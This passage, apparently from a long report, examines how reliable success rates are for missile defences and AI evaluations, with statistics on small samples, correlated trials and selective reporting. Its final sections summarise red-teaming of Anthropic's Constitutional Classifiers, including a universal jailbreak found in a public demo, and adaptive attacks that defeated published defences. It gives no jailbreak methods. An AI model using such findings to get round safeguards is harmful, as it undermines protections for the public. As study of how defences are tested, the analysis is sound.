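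These losses are consistent with a 90 percent interception rate. If Iran fires 40 missiles at a defence that stops 90 percent of them, four should get through, and one can kill several people. But the losses do show that the defence at that base did not stop "almost everything" over those three days, unless Iran fired far more missiles at it than anyone has reported.

### Postol's claim of 2 to 3 percent

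Theodore Postol, who had challenged the Army's scores in 1991, has made the most extreme claim of failure. He told an interviewer in March 2026 that missile defences fail 95 percent of the time, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *MIT profesöründe ezber bozan açıklama*. The Iranian news agency ABNA's *ایرانی میزائلوں روکنے کی شرح 3 فیصد سے بھی کم تھی* summarises a later interview, in which he put the success rate of systems such as the Patriot PAC-3 at around 2 to 3 percent and said that more than 95 percent of Iranian missiles had reached their targets. Blevins lists two video presentations of Postol's evidence, from June and July.

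Postol counts an interception as successful if there is a large, steady explosion in the air, after which the warhead does not continue towards the ground. In many videos, he says, the missile flies on after the interceptor explodes and then blows up on the ground. A video that really shows this is strong evidence of a failure, for the same reasons as in 1991. But the PAC-3 is designed to destroy a missile by colliding with it, and a collision might break up a warhead without setting off its explosive, which could produce a smaller flash than Postol's criterion requires. Zimmerman asked of the 1991 tapes whether the object flying on was really the warhead, and the same question applies here.

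Calculating a success rate from videos requires a list of engagements as the denominator, a score for each engagement and a rule for unclear cases. Lewis and Postol provided these for 1991, but the summaries of Postol's 2026 interviews contain none of them. People are also more likely to post video of a missile exploding in a city than of a faint flash high above it, so a collection of online videos will overrepresent failures.

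This selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. Suppose that the defenders really stop 90 percent of missiles, and that a failure is *r* times as likely as a success to end up in the collection. The share of successes among the videos is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × *r*)

If the true rate is 90 percent, *r* must be about 290 for this to be 3 percent. If the true rate is 50 percent, *r* need only be about 32. Selection alone therefore does not easily turn 90 percent into 3, although less selection would be needed if the criterion for kills were strict.

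Impact counts are the best available test of Postol's claim, and they are strong evidence against it. Iran fired about 450 missiles at Israel in four weeks. Even if only 200 of them carried a single large warhead, a 95 percent hit rate would mean about 190 large explosions on their targets. Armstrong counts at least nine in populated areas. Censors could conceal hits on military bases, but concealing most of the other 180 or so would be extremely difficult in a small country where so many people have phones.

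Israel relies mainly on other interceptors, so the Gulf is a fairer test of Patriot. Cicurel counts roughly 1,000 ballistic missiles fired at Gulf states and just over 90 ballistic missile hits in the entire war. If Patriots had faced all 1,000 and stopped 3 percent, 970 warheads would have remained. THAAD would have destroyed some of them, and others would have broken down or fallen in the sea or the desert. Many hits could also have gone unreported at bases closed to the public. Even so, several hundred warheads would have to be missing from the record for Postol's figure to be right.

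*Najlošije čuvana tajna američke vojske*, published by the Croatian broadcaster N1, summarises a column by Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional adviser who sides with Postol. Wheeler says Postol's preliminary analysis puts Patriot's success rate below 5 percent. He also cites the Pentagon's inspector general, who reported that Iran had destroyed hundreds of American and allied targets and caused four to nine billion dollars of damage. This is serious evidence that weapons got through the defence, but it does not support a rate as low as 5 percent. Cicurel had already counted about 270 hits by drones and ballistic missiles in March and still arrived at a rate of over 90 percent.

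Postol's opponents have mostly responded with assertions. McBeth, a military commentator, writes that Patriot and THAAD "worked" and that some of the criticism is serious but some is contrarianism for clicks. Patriot very likely did intercept some ballistic missiles, but so would a system that stopped only 30 percent of them.

Neither the 3 percent nor the 90 percent interception rate claimed for Patriot is based on a public list of engagements that others could rescore. Postol wants Congress to demand the raw data from every interception and have independent engineers examine it, which would test his own figure as rigorously as the Army's. In 1992 GAO reviewed the Army's evidence for its Patriot kills. This time, according to N1, a GAO director has confirmed that the agency has not assessed how Patriot and THAAD performed in the war and does not plan to.

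## How many trials a success rate needs

If the US Army published undisputed scores for every Patriot engagement in the 2026 war, we would know how many missiles Patriot stopped in those engagements, but not how many it would stop in the next ones. A defence that stops 80 percent of missiles in the long run can stop 90 percent one week and 70 percent the next by luck. Luck can change the rate more when there are fewer cases. There are few missile-defence tests, and some of the most widely quoted AI results come from only ten runs.

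### Nine successes in ten trials

Statisticians usually start from the binomial model. It assumes *n* trials that each end in success or failure, with the same chance of success *p* every time, and it assumes that the trials are independent, so that one result does not change the odds of another. The chance of exactly *x* successes is then

[*n*! / (*x*! (*n* − *x*)!)] × *p*<sup>*x*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *x*</sup>

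The part in brackets counts the possible orders of successes and failures, and the rest is the chance of any one order.

Suppose a system with a true success rate *p* succeeds in nine trials out of ten. If *p* is low, nine or more successes are unlikely. Their probability is 10*p*<sup>9</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>10</sup>, which falls to 2.5 percent as *p* falls to 0.555. If *p* is very high, even one failure is unlikely. The probability of nine or fewer successes is 1 − *p*<sup>10</sup>, which falls to 2.5 percent as *p* rises to 0.997. The rates between these limits, from about 55.5 to 99.7 percent, form the exact 95 percent confidence interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval. The 95 percent means that if many testers repeated the study and each computed an interval this way, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

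Many publications calculate a 95 percent interval with a shortcut based on the normal curve, taking the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / *n*). For nine successes in ten, this gives 71 to 109 percent. For ten in ten, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the system never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the shortcut on 80,000 simulated evaluations whose true rates they knew. Even with 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

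Bowyer and colleagues also consider the exact interval too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval, a better approximation that gives 60 to 98 percent here. Some excess caution seems acceptable in a claim about safety. With either interval, ten trials are too few to distinguish a system that fails one time in 50 from one that fails two times in five.

Extra trials narrow the confidence interval slowly, because halving its width takes about four times as many trials. Ninety successes in 100 trials give an exact 95 percent confidence interval of 82 to 95 percent, and 900 in 1,000 give 88 to 92 percent.

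### Testing without a failure

Engineers often want to show only that a system is at least as good as some required rate *R*. The cheapest way is to run *n* trials and accept the system if none of them fails. If the true rate were only *R*, the chance of *n* straight successes would be *R*<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim the rate with confidence *C*, the tester needs that chance to be no more than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms of *R*<sup>*n*</sup> = 1 − *C* gives

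*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

which the tester rounds up. Showing 90 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence takes 22 straight successes, and showing 95 percent at 95 percent confidence takes 59. Jose (2023) calls this the success run theorem and describes it as one of the most common justifications for a sample size in quality control.

The same equation shows how high the failure rate could still be after *n* trials without a failure. If *q* is the upper 95 percent limit on that rate, then (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = −2.996. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

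| Trials, all successful | Upper 95 percent limit on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent | 30 percent |
| 22 | 13 percent | 14 percent |
| 59 | 5.0 percent | 5.1 percent |
| 100 | 3.0 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 300 | 1.0 percent | 1.0 percent |

(These limits are one-sided: the whole 5 percent allowance for error goes to the upper end, whereas the interval for nine in ten splits it between both ends.)

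Medical researchers use the formula to plan small safety studies. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, take the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31 percent of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none of them loses any hearing, the doctors can be 90 percent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 percent. That result justifies a larger trial, but the rate could still be 20 or 25 percent. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small study saw no harm. Similarly, if a company reports 20 attacks on its AI system and no successes, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

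Good systems often fail a zero-failure test. A system with a true success rate of 95 percent, comfortably above the 90 percent the test is meant to show, gets through 22 trials without a failure only about a third of the time. Testers can allow for one failure if they plan for it, but they then need 38 trials. They cannot restart the count after each failure, because even a system with a true rate of 85 percent will produce 22 successes in a row after about 230 trials on average. Running that many trials would be too expensive with missiles but might take only an afternoon with an AI system.

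### Three runs in ten, then six

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's computer network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

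The exact 95 percent interval is about 7 to 65 percent for 3 successes in 10 runs, and about 26 to 88 percent for 6 in 10. These intervals overlap heavily, but overlap is a poorer test of whether two rates differ than how often chance would produce such a gap. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get six or more of their nine combined successes about 18 percent of the time, so the gap is only weak evidence of improvement. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 percent at the usual significance level.

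The newer version also completed another simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. If the earlier version also had ten attempts and the two were equally capable, all three successes would go to the newer one by luck about 11 percent of the time. The two results together make a real improvement likely, but its size is still very uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but this does not establish that it equals the earlier Mythos Preview, because either model's true rate could be several times the other's.

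The model completed this attack three times, so we don't need a confidence interval to conclude that it can. For someone defending a similar network, that may matter more than the exact success rate. But whether a model is the first to succeed depends partly on how many tries the others had. Several older models had only five runs at the full budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would fail all five about 17 percent of the time.

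AISI also publishes a chart of the average number of steps each model completed, which gives more information from ten runs than a pass-or-fail count does. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April, compared with 16 for the next best model. The shading around each line shows the range from the worst run to the best. A reader could easily mistake it for a confidence interval, but the range tends to widen as testers add runs, while a confidence interval narrows.

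Small gaps between AI models are common even in larger tests. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, reanalyses one public comparison of many models and finds that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Repeated runs and related questions

The interval of 7 to 65 percent applies to more runs of the same model on the same simulated network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a single task that testers run several times. The repetitions measure how much the model's own randomness matters but cannot show how the model would do on a different network. A claim about company networks in general has a sample size of one, or two with Cooling Tower, no matter how many runs AISI adds.

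*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance published in February 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that the test might have contained. These are different quantities to estimate, so each needs its own interval. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also includes the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

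A missile defence success rate can likewise describe past engagements or forecast future ones. If the Army's scores for 1991 were right, Patriot succeeded in 26 of 44 engagements, or 59 percent. That figure has no sampling error as a description of the war, but as a forecast for similar engagements it has an interval of about 43 to 74 percent.

Running each question several times does help, up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula. With *n* questions and *K* answers to each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves it) is

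(*V*<sub>between</sub> + *V*<sub>within</sub> / *K*) / *n*

where *V*<sub>between</sub> reflects differences in difficulty between questions and *V*<sub>within</sub> the model's inconsistency on a single question. More answers reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, where difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. An analyst who counts every answer as a separate question will therefore publish an interval that is too narrow. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) deals with the opposite difficulty, in which testers can afford only a few runs of each item, by using models that let the success rate vary from item to item.

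Different questions can also be related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. For one set of real results, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he accounted for the shared passages. The 9,622 questions therefore provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

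The size of the effect depends on how many items share a source and how strongly their results go together. If each source supplies *m* items, and ρ is the correlation between two items from the same source, the variance grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template generates many variants, to measure how drawing several problems from the same template affects the precision of a score. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across random draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the target score only 51 percent of the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so the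 design effect was 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, and the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

The correction can also be small. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a correlation within projects of only about 0.03, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 random ones. Evaluators therefore need to measure the correlation, which takes data from several sources. When Qiu drew all 40 tasks from one project and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects, the intervals never contained the true value, because it is impossible to tell how much projects differ from data on only one, just as it is impossible to tell how much networks differ from a single simulated network.

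AISI does allow for differences between tasks when it estimates how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete 80 percent of the time. It computes the error bars by repeatedly drawing a random sample of tasks, and then a random sample of runs. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Although Mythos Preview completed all six on every run, six tasks are so few that its failure rate on tasks of that length could still be as high as 39 percent. AISI therefore reports large upper error bars for the model.

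Interceptions on the same night of a war can also be correlated, because the missiles may be of one type, follow similar paths, and face the same radar and tired crews. If the correlation between 60 engagements in one night were just 0.1, the design effect would be 6.9, and the night would provide as much information as about nine independent engagements. An interval that treated all 60 as independent would be far too narrow for predicting the next night's results.

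Draft guidance from NIST, open for comment until the end of March 2026, recommends that AI evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. The guidance is voluntary, and an evaluator who follows it could still publish a misleading interval by leaving out how many separate sources the test items came from.

### Stopping early and leaving out trials

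A developer who watches the results come in can stop testing when the success rate looks high. Suppose a system's true success rate is 80 percent, and the developer wants to announce at least 90. With a fixed plan of 20 trials, the chance of at least 18 successes is about 21 percent. Now suppose the developer checks the score after ten trials, stops if there are at least nine successes, and otherwise continues to 20. The chance of announcing 90 percent or more rises to about 41 percent. Even if the developer reports every trial accurately, the binomial interval no longer has its stated coverage, because the number of trials depended on the results.

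Fixing the number of trials in advance solves this problem. Statisticians can also check the results at planned points before the end, if they require stronger evidence at each check. Armies cannot fix the number of missiles an enemy fires, but they choose when to announce a rate, and governments are more likely to announce one after a night when most interceptions succeeded.

Testers can also change a rate by excluding some trials. On a missile range, they may declare a "no-test" if the target breaks up on its own or the range's equipment fails. This is reasonable, since such a trial cannot show whether the interceptor works. The equivalent in an AI evaluation is a run that ends because a server crashed.

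Excluding trials can bias a success rate when testers look for reasons only after a failure. Suppose a system succeeds in seven of ten trials, and the testers examine the three failures and find that two involved a defective target. They drop both and report seven out of eight, or 88 percent instead of 70. If nobody examined the seven successes as closely, they may include defective targets too, some of which made interception easier. To avoid this, testers can write the no-test rule beforehand and have someone who doesn't know the outcome apply it. A reader who has only the published numbers can calculate the lowest and highest possible rates, which are 70 percent if the two dropped trials count as failures and 90 percent if they count as successes.

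### Several shots at one target

Counting trials also matters when a defence fires several interceptors at each missile. The salvo formula, 1 − (1 − *k*)<sup>*n*</sup>, gives the chance that at least one of *n* interceptors succeeds, where *k* is each interceptor's chance of success. It holds only if their failures are independent.

People miscalculate combined chances of success even when lives depend on them. The podcast *97% Invincible* (Stein, Lewis and LaFoy, 2017), about President Trump's claim for the US homeland defence, recounts a story from the memoirs of General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Franks asked an Air Force general for the chance that a single aircraft would succeed in a planned strike, and was told 0.5. He asked what it would take to reach 100 percent, and was told two planes. The chance that at least one of two planes succeeds is 75 percent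 if their failures are independent, and lower if something such as wrong information about the target's location would defeat both.

Four interceptors that succeed or fail independently would have Trump's 97 percent chance of at least one kill if each succeeded about 58 percent of the time. The test record of 10 successes in 18 was close to that rate, but its exact 95 percent confidence interval is 31 to 78 percent. At those limits, the chance of at least one kill ranges from 77 to 99.8 percent, before any allowance for the scripted conditions of the tests.

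The uncertainty grows with the size of the attack. Against 11 missiles, with four interceptors for each, the same limits put the chance of stopping all of them between 6 and 98 percent. Panda and Narang's estimate of 66 percent lies inside this range, but the test record was also consistent with a defence that almost always lets at least one missile through and with one that almost never does. The American Physical Society's later count of 11 successes in 20 tests only slightly narrows the interval for each interceptor, to between 32 and 77 percent.

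All of these figures leave out shared faults, the common mode failures in Wilkening's model. Suppose that each interceptor succeeds 90 percent of the time overall, but that in 5 percent of cases a shared fault defeats every interceptor at once. In the other 95 percent of cases, each interceptor must then succeed 0.90 / 0.95, or 94.7 percent, of the time. The chance that at least one of two interceptors succeeds is

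0.95 × [1 − (1 − 0.947)<sup>2</sup>] ≈ 0.947

Independent failures would have given 99 percent. The defence lets through one missile in 19 instead of one in 100.

Tests of one interceptor against one target measure *k*, but not whether interceptors tend to fail together. They can reveal a shared fault only if it occurs during a test and someone identifies the cause. By the zero-failure rule, 59 tests are needed for a 95 percent chance that a fault present in 5 percent of cases will appear at least once. With 18 tests, there is about a 40 percent chance that it never appears.

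### The software fault at Dhahran

A shared fault kept a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from stopping a Scud in 1991. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the software in the battery's weapons control computer, which made a small error in its tracking calculation. The error grew for as long as the system stayed on. After more than 100 hours, it was so large that the system looked for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. Extra interceptors would have made no difference, since they all depended on the same calculation.

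The fault also violates the binomial model's assumption of a constant chance of success, because a Patriot battery was better at finding a Scud just after its crew switched it on than four days later. If every test begins with a fresh start and ends within a few hours, a thousand straight successes don't show how the battery performs in its hundredth hour. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3 percent, which would be correct for batteries that had just started. The Army had never used Patriot against ballistic missiles before the war and did not expect crews to run it continuously for long periods, so it had little reason to test for this decline.

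The warning came from measurements of accuracy rather than a count of hits and misses. Two weeks before the failure, Army officials received Israeli data indicating some loss of accuracy after eight hours of continuous running. An error that grows steadily can show up in a few hours of such measurements, long before it causes a miss. The Army modified the software, but according to GAO the new version reached Dhahran the day after the Scud hit.

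## From the test to a real opponent

The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed after its crew had run it for longer than the Army had expected any crew to. Iraq's missiles were also unlike the targets Patriot faced in its tests. Even a success rate based on flawless records and many trials can be a poor forecast if the opponent or the conditions differ from those in the test.

### Patriot's prewar tests

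The Army said its engineering tests of the PAC-2, the version of Patriot it sent to the Gulf, were completely successful against missile targets. According to Hildreth, the claim covered tests before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and during the build-up that followed. The PAC-2 was very new, and the United States had three of the missiles when the build-up began and 480 by January 1991.

Iraq's engineers then made those results less relevant, probably unintentionally, by building a lengthened Scud that broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere. Sullivan and colleagues give three possible reasons for the breakup. The missile re-entered faster than the Soviet original, so the air pushed on it much harder. Its longer tanks and lighter warhead moved its centre of gravity backwards, which made it less stable. Its body may also have been at a steep angle to its direction of travel, in which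 case the air would have bent it sideways.

A Patriot's nearly head-on approach works best if the incoming missile's path is predictable. If a broken Scud's warhead section accelerates sideways at 5 g, it moves about 6 metres off its path in half a second, and a Patriot had to explode within 5 to 10 metres to destroy it. The radar also had to deal with a stream of debris, and the Israelis spent part of the war studying how to stop wasting interceptors on the pieces.

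The Army's claim about its tests may well have been true. Another hundred tests against the same targets would have narrowed the confidence interval, but the test success rate would have been no better at predicting how often the system would succeed against missiles that fell apart.

### An interception test from launch to verdict

The most recent interception test of the US homeland system in the public record, FTG-12, took place over the Pacific on 11 December 2023. The Missile Defense Agency announced in *Flight Test Ground Based Midcourse Defense-12 (FTG-12)* (2023) that an upgraded interceptor had hit an intermediate-range missile. The agency, part of the Pentagon, develops the system and runs its tests.

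The War Zone's *This is exactly how the latest ballistic missile defense test worked* follows the agency's account of the sequence. After the target's launch, a fire-control centre at Schriever in Colorado used early tracking data to direct the Sea-Based X-band Radar, a large radar on a floating platform, towards the target. The radar tracked the target, distinguished it from nearby objects, and sent the data back. The crew then launched the interceptor from Vandenberg in California. The radar was already at what the agency called its "test support position", so the testers had chosen its location.

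The crew's task is also easier in other ways than it would be in a war. Edward Markey, a US senator and critic of the programme, complained in a letter to the defence secretary (Markey, 2025) that the tests have had known targets, no realistic decoys and perfectly timed launches. Early tests were even easier. In the first successful interception, in 1999, data from the test range, rather than from the defence's own sensors, guided the interceptor, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. A list of tests on the blog Mostly Missile Defense (2013) shows only one night launch of an interceptor, in 2002, and a flight test in 2005 that the agency postponed for a day because of the weather.

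The evidence that an interceptor hit its target is much better than anything the Army had in 1991. Defense One's *MDA scores another successful ballistic missile defense test* (2008) lists four radars that tracked the target in a test that December. They were in Alaska, in California, on a Navy ship and on the floating platform. Officials could then study telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground in flight. These records would show a miss, so the result counts as confirmed.

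Even so, two Pentagon offices disagree about one test, FTG-02, in which an interceptor struck its target a glancing blow in September 2006. The agency scores the test as a hit. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office reviews weapons tests independently of the weapons' developers, called it "a hit but not a kill". The two offices seem to agree about what happened but differ over what counts as success.

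According to *GMD test table*, a compilation of the system's tests, the agency declares a no-test only when the target fails and the interceptor is not launched, so no interceptor has missed. The agency has done this once for the homeland system, in May 2007, and seems to apply the rule honestly. It scored tests in 2004 and 2005 as failures when the interceptors did not leave their silos, the first because of a software fault and the second because a support arm did not retract.

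### Sixty percent or one hundred

The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021), its newest full list, gives the homeland system 12 successful intercepts in 19 attempts since 1999. But it also lists eight failures, which would make 20 attempts. The discrepancy probably comes from FTG-11, a March 2019 test in which the agency fired two interceptors at one target. The headline figure appears to count both interceptors as successes but the test as a single attempt.

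FTG-12 brings the record up to date. American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) calls it the programme's 13th intercept, which fits the agency's way of counting, though the same tests support several success rates.

| Cases counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tests, as the agency scores them | 12 of 20 | 60 percent |
| All tests, with the glancing blow as a failure | 11 of 20 | 55 percent |
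| All interceptors, as the agency scores them | 13 of 21 | 62 percent |
| Tests since 2006, when interceptors built like those in service replaced prototypes | 7 of 10 | 70 percent |
| Tests since June 2014 | 4 of 4 | 100 percent |

The American Physical Society's count of 11 successes in 20 tests matches the second row. *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (Grego, 2014) counted 8 successes in 17 tests, while the agency counted 9. Three more successes have followed.

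The last row became the subject of public argument in October 2025, after the film *A House of Dynamite* showed the system failing to stop a nuclear missile and a character called its chances a coin toss. According to Markey, who cites Bloomberg, the agency replied in an internal memo that the interceptors had "displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". That figure is accurate, but it covers four tests. A system that works only half the time would pass four in a row about once in 16 attempts. The period also begins just after three consecutive failures between 2010 and 2013.

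The agency has a reason to prefer recent tests, because it has changed the interceptor since the failures, and a prototype's faults in 2000 are weak evidence about a missile built in 2020. But the recent tests did not cover every design in the silos. In 2019 Janes reported that the older kill vehicle design had not flown in a test since it failed in July 2013.

The agency's most favourable long-run figure combines results from several weapons. Its 2021 record reports 92 successes in 112 attempts, or 82 percent, across all its programmes that destroy missiles by collision. These include shorter-range systems such as THAAD, which succeeded in all 16 attempts, so the combined rate does not measure how well the defence against intercontinental missiles performs.

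### Decoys, salvos and simulations

DOT&E assesses the whole American missile defence in *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of its annual report for fiscal year 2025. It says the homeland system has demonstrated a capability against "a small number" of missiles with "simple countermeasures" (decoys and other devices that help a warhead get past a defence), provided that all the supporting sensors are available. It gives no percentage for this capability.

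The office will not draw a stronger conclusion because the tests have covered too few kinds of countermeasure, too little jamming and too few large attacks. The agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new capability, which makes the test less operationally realistic. Since 2021 the office has warned that adversaries develop missiles faster than the agency can develop targets and computer models to represent them.

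A decoy that fools the sensors defeats every interceptor at once, like the other shared faults in Wilkening's model. Suppose four interceptors together have a 97 percent chance of a kill when the sensors pick out the real warhead. If the sensors do so only half the time, the overall chance falls to about 49 percent. Tests against simple countermeasures help to measure the chance of a kill once the sensors have found the warhead, but they reveal very little about how often a more inventive enemy would fool the sensors.

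The agency has tested a salvo against a single target only once, in FTG-11. The second interceptor launched about 50 seconds after the first and hit an object other than the warhead, as the testers had intended. In a real engagement, the later interceptors would have to look for a surviving warhead among the debris of earlier collisions. DOT&E says the agency has not yet validated its computer models of such debris.

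Simulation is the most plausible way to estimate a success rate for real attacks from 20 flights. Engineers use a model to predict the result of a flight test, then compare the prediction with the measurements. If the two agree, they can run the model thousands of times with different missiles, decoys and timings. The agency's record describes its flight tests partly as a source of data for this purpose. But agreement in a test with simple countermeasures gives little reason to trust the model on complex ones, which is why DOT&E wants independent experts to approve each model for a stated use. It reports that approvals have become more frequent but that significant gaps remain. In fiscal year 2024 the agency withdrew funding from a detailed simulation of the whole system, and DOT&E says that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without one.

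The agency has also run fewer tests than it planned. GAO has reported that the agency misses its annual testing goals, and Buontempo, Hong and colleagues, in *Independent Assessment of Missile Defense Agency Processes for Flight Test Planning*, quote a 2020 GAO finding that this had gone on for a decade. In December 2024 DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan because the plan lacked resources. The agency has since obtained money to replace an important test ship. DOT&E's list of tests for fiscal year 2025 includes no live interception by the homeland system. In June 2025 a new radar tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile, and the system simulated the shot.

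Combat data can fill some of these gaps for the regional defences. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent tester, calls the agency's analysis of recent real engagements "highly valuable". But it says it has no access to the Army's performance data for Patriot, the American interceptor with the longest combat record, so it cannot check the claims made for that system.

### The agency's replies

The agency rejects the charge that its tests are unrealistic. In May 2017 it hit an ICBM-class target for the first time. The next day its director, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, said the test was realistic and had replicated a threat that worried the agency, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the agency also disputed an American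 Physical Society study that found the defence inadequate even against a small North Korean attack.

Its better argument concerns the purpose of testing. Of the homeland interception tests up to 2019, only those in 2017 and 2019 were operational tests, which examine a weapon as its users would employ it. The others were developmental tests, in which engineers try a design and expect to find faults. The current director, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, told Congress in written testimony (Collins 2026) that frequent testing reduces risk by making sure new components are ready before they join the system. He plans to test at least once a quarter.

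The list of failures partly supports this argument. In five of the eight failures, the kill vehicle never got to look for the target, because two interceptors stayed in their silos and three kill vehicles did not separate from their boosters. Engineers can find and fix such faults, and a rate that includes them probably understates how well a repaired interceptor would do against an easy target. But the separation failures occurred in 2000, 2002 and 2013, so fixing one fault did not rule out another with the same result. The argument also weakens the claim of 100 percent, because an agency that rejects its early failures as a measure of reliability can't consistently offer a few later successes as one.

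Collins adds that the agency has improved the system's ability to identify warheads among countermeasures, and that a new interceptor with several kill vehicles will make its first full test flights in 2029. He says that the defences in the 2026 war with Iran performed "exactly as intended". That statement covers Patriot, THAAD and the Navy's Aegis ships, so it is not evidence about the homeland system, which faces longer-range missiles and works differently.

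According to *The "Golden Dome"*, the abstract of a physics talk, the American Physical Society concluded in 2025 that the system could not reliably defend against more than "the simplest attacks". This is compatible with DOT&E's verdict that the system has shown it *can* stop a few simple missiles, although it sounds much harsher.

### A filter for dangerous requests

Developers of AI safeguards can test far more cheaply than the Missile Defense Agency, but their opponents can also change an attack within minutes. A well-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). These separate AI models screen what users send to the main model and what it writes back, and they can stop a reply partway through. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples it generated from a written list of permitted and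 forbidden content. Their main purpose was to block help with weapons such as chemical ones.

Anthropic first had people attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, with a reward of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get all ten answers, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic revised it.

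It then tested the revised version automatically with 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7 percent. A company could reasonably summarise this as blocking over 95 percent of attempts, if it added that the attempts came from its own fixed collection.

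In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration system for about a week. Some 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The first trial, in which no one found a universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, had not ruled this out. It tested a stricter prototype, and even for that prototype it did not show that a universal jailbreak was impossible. If discoveries come at random at a constant rate, the rule of three puts the upper 95 percent limit on that rate for the prototype at about one per 1,000 hours.

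Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that examines each reply together with the conversation that led to it. A first check that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a second that uses more. Anthropic reported that this version refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak. The lower refusal rate is a clear gain. There is weaker evidence that the system is harder to jailbreak, since a filter that averaged one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours would get through 1,700 hours without one about 63 percent of the time. Hours are also a crude measure, because an expert can do in one hour what takes a beginner many.

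Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers, who study a defence and adjust their attacks to it, defeated 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. A low rate against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an opponent who can see it and keep trying. A single success also matters more with AI systems than with missile defence, because a missile that gets through does its damage once, while a person who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse or share it until the developer blocks it.

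### The software around a model

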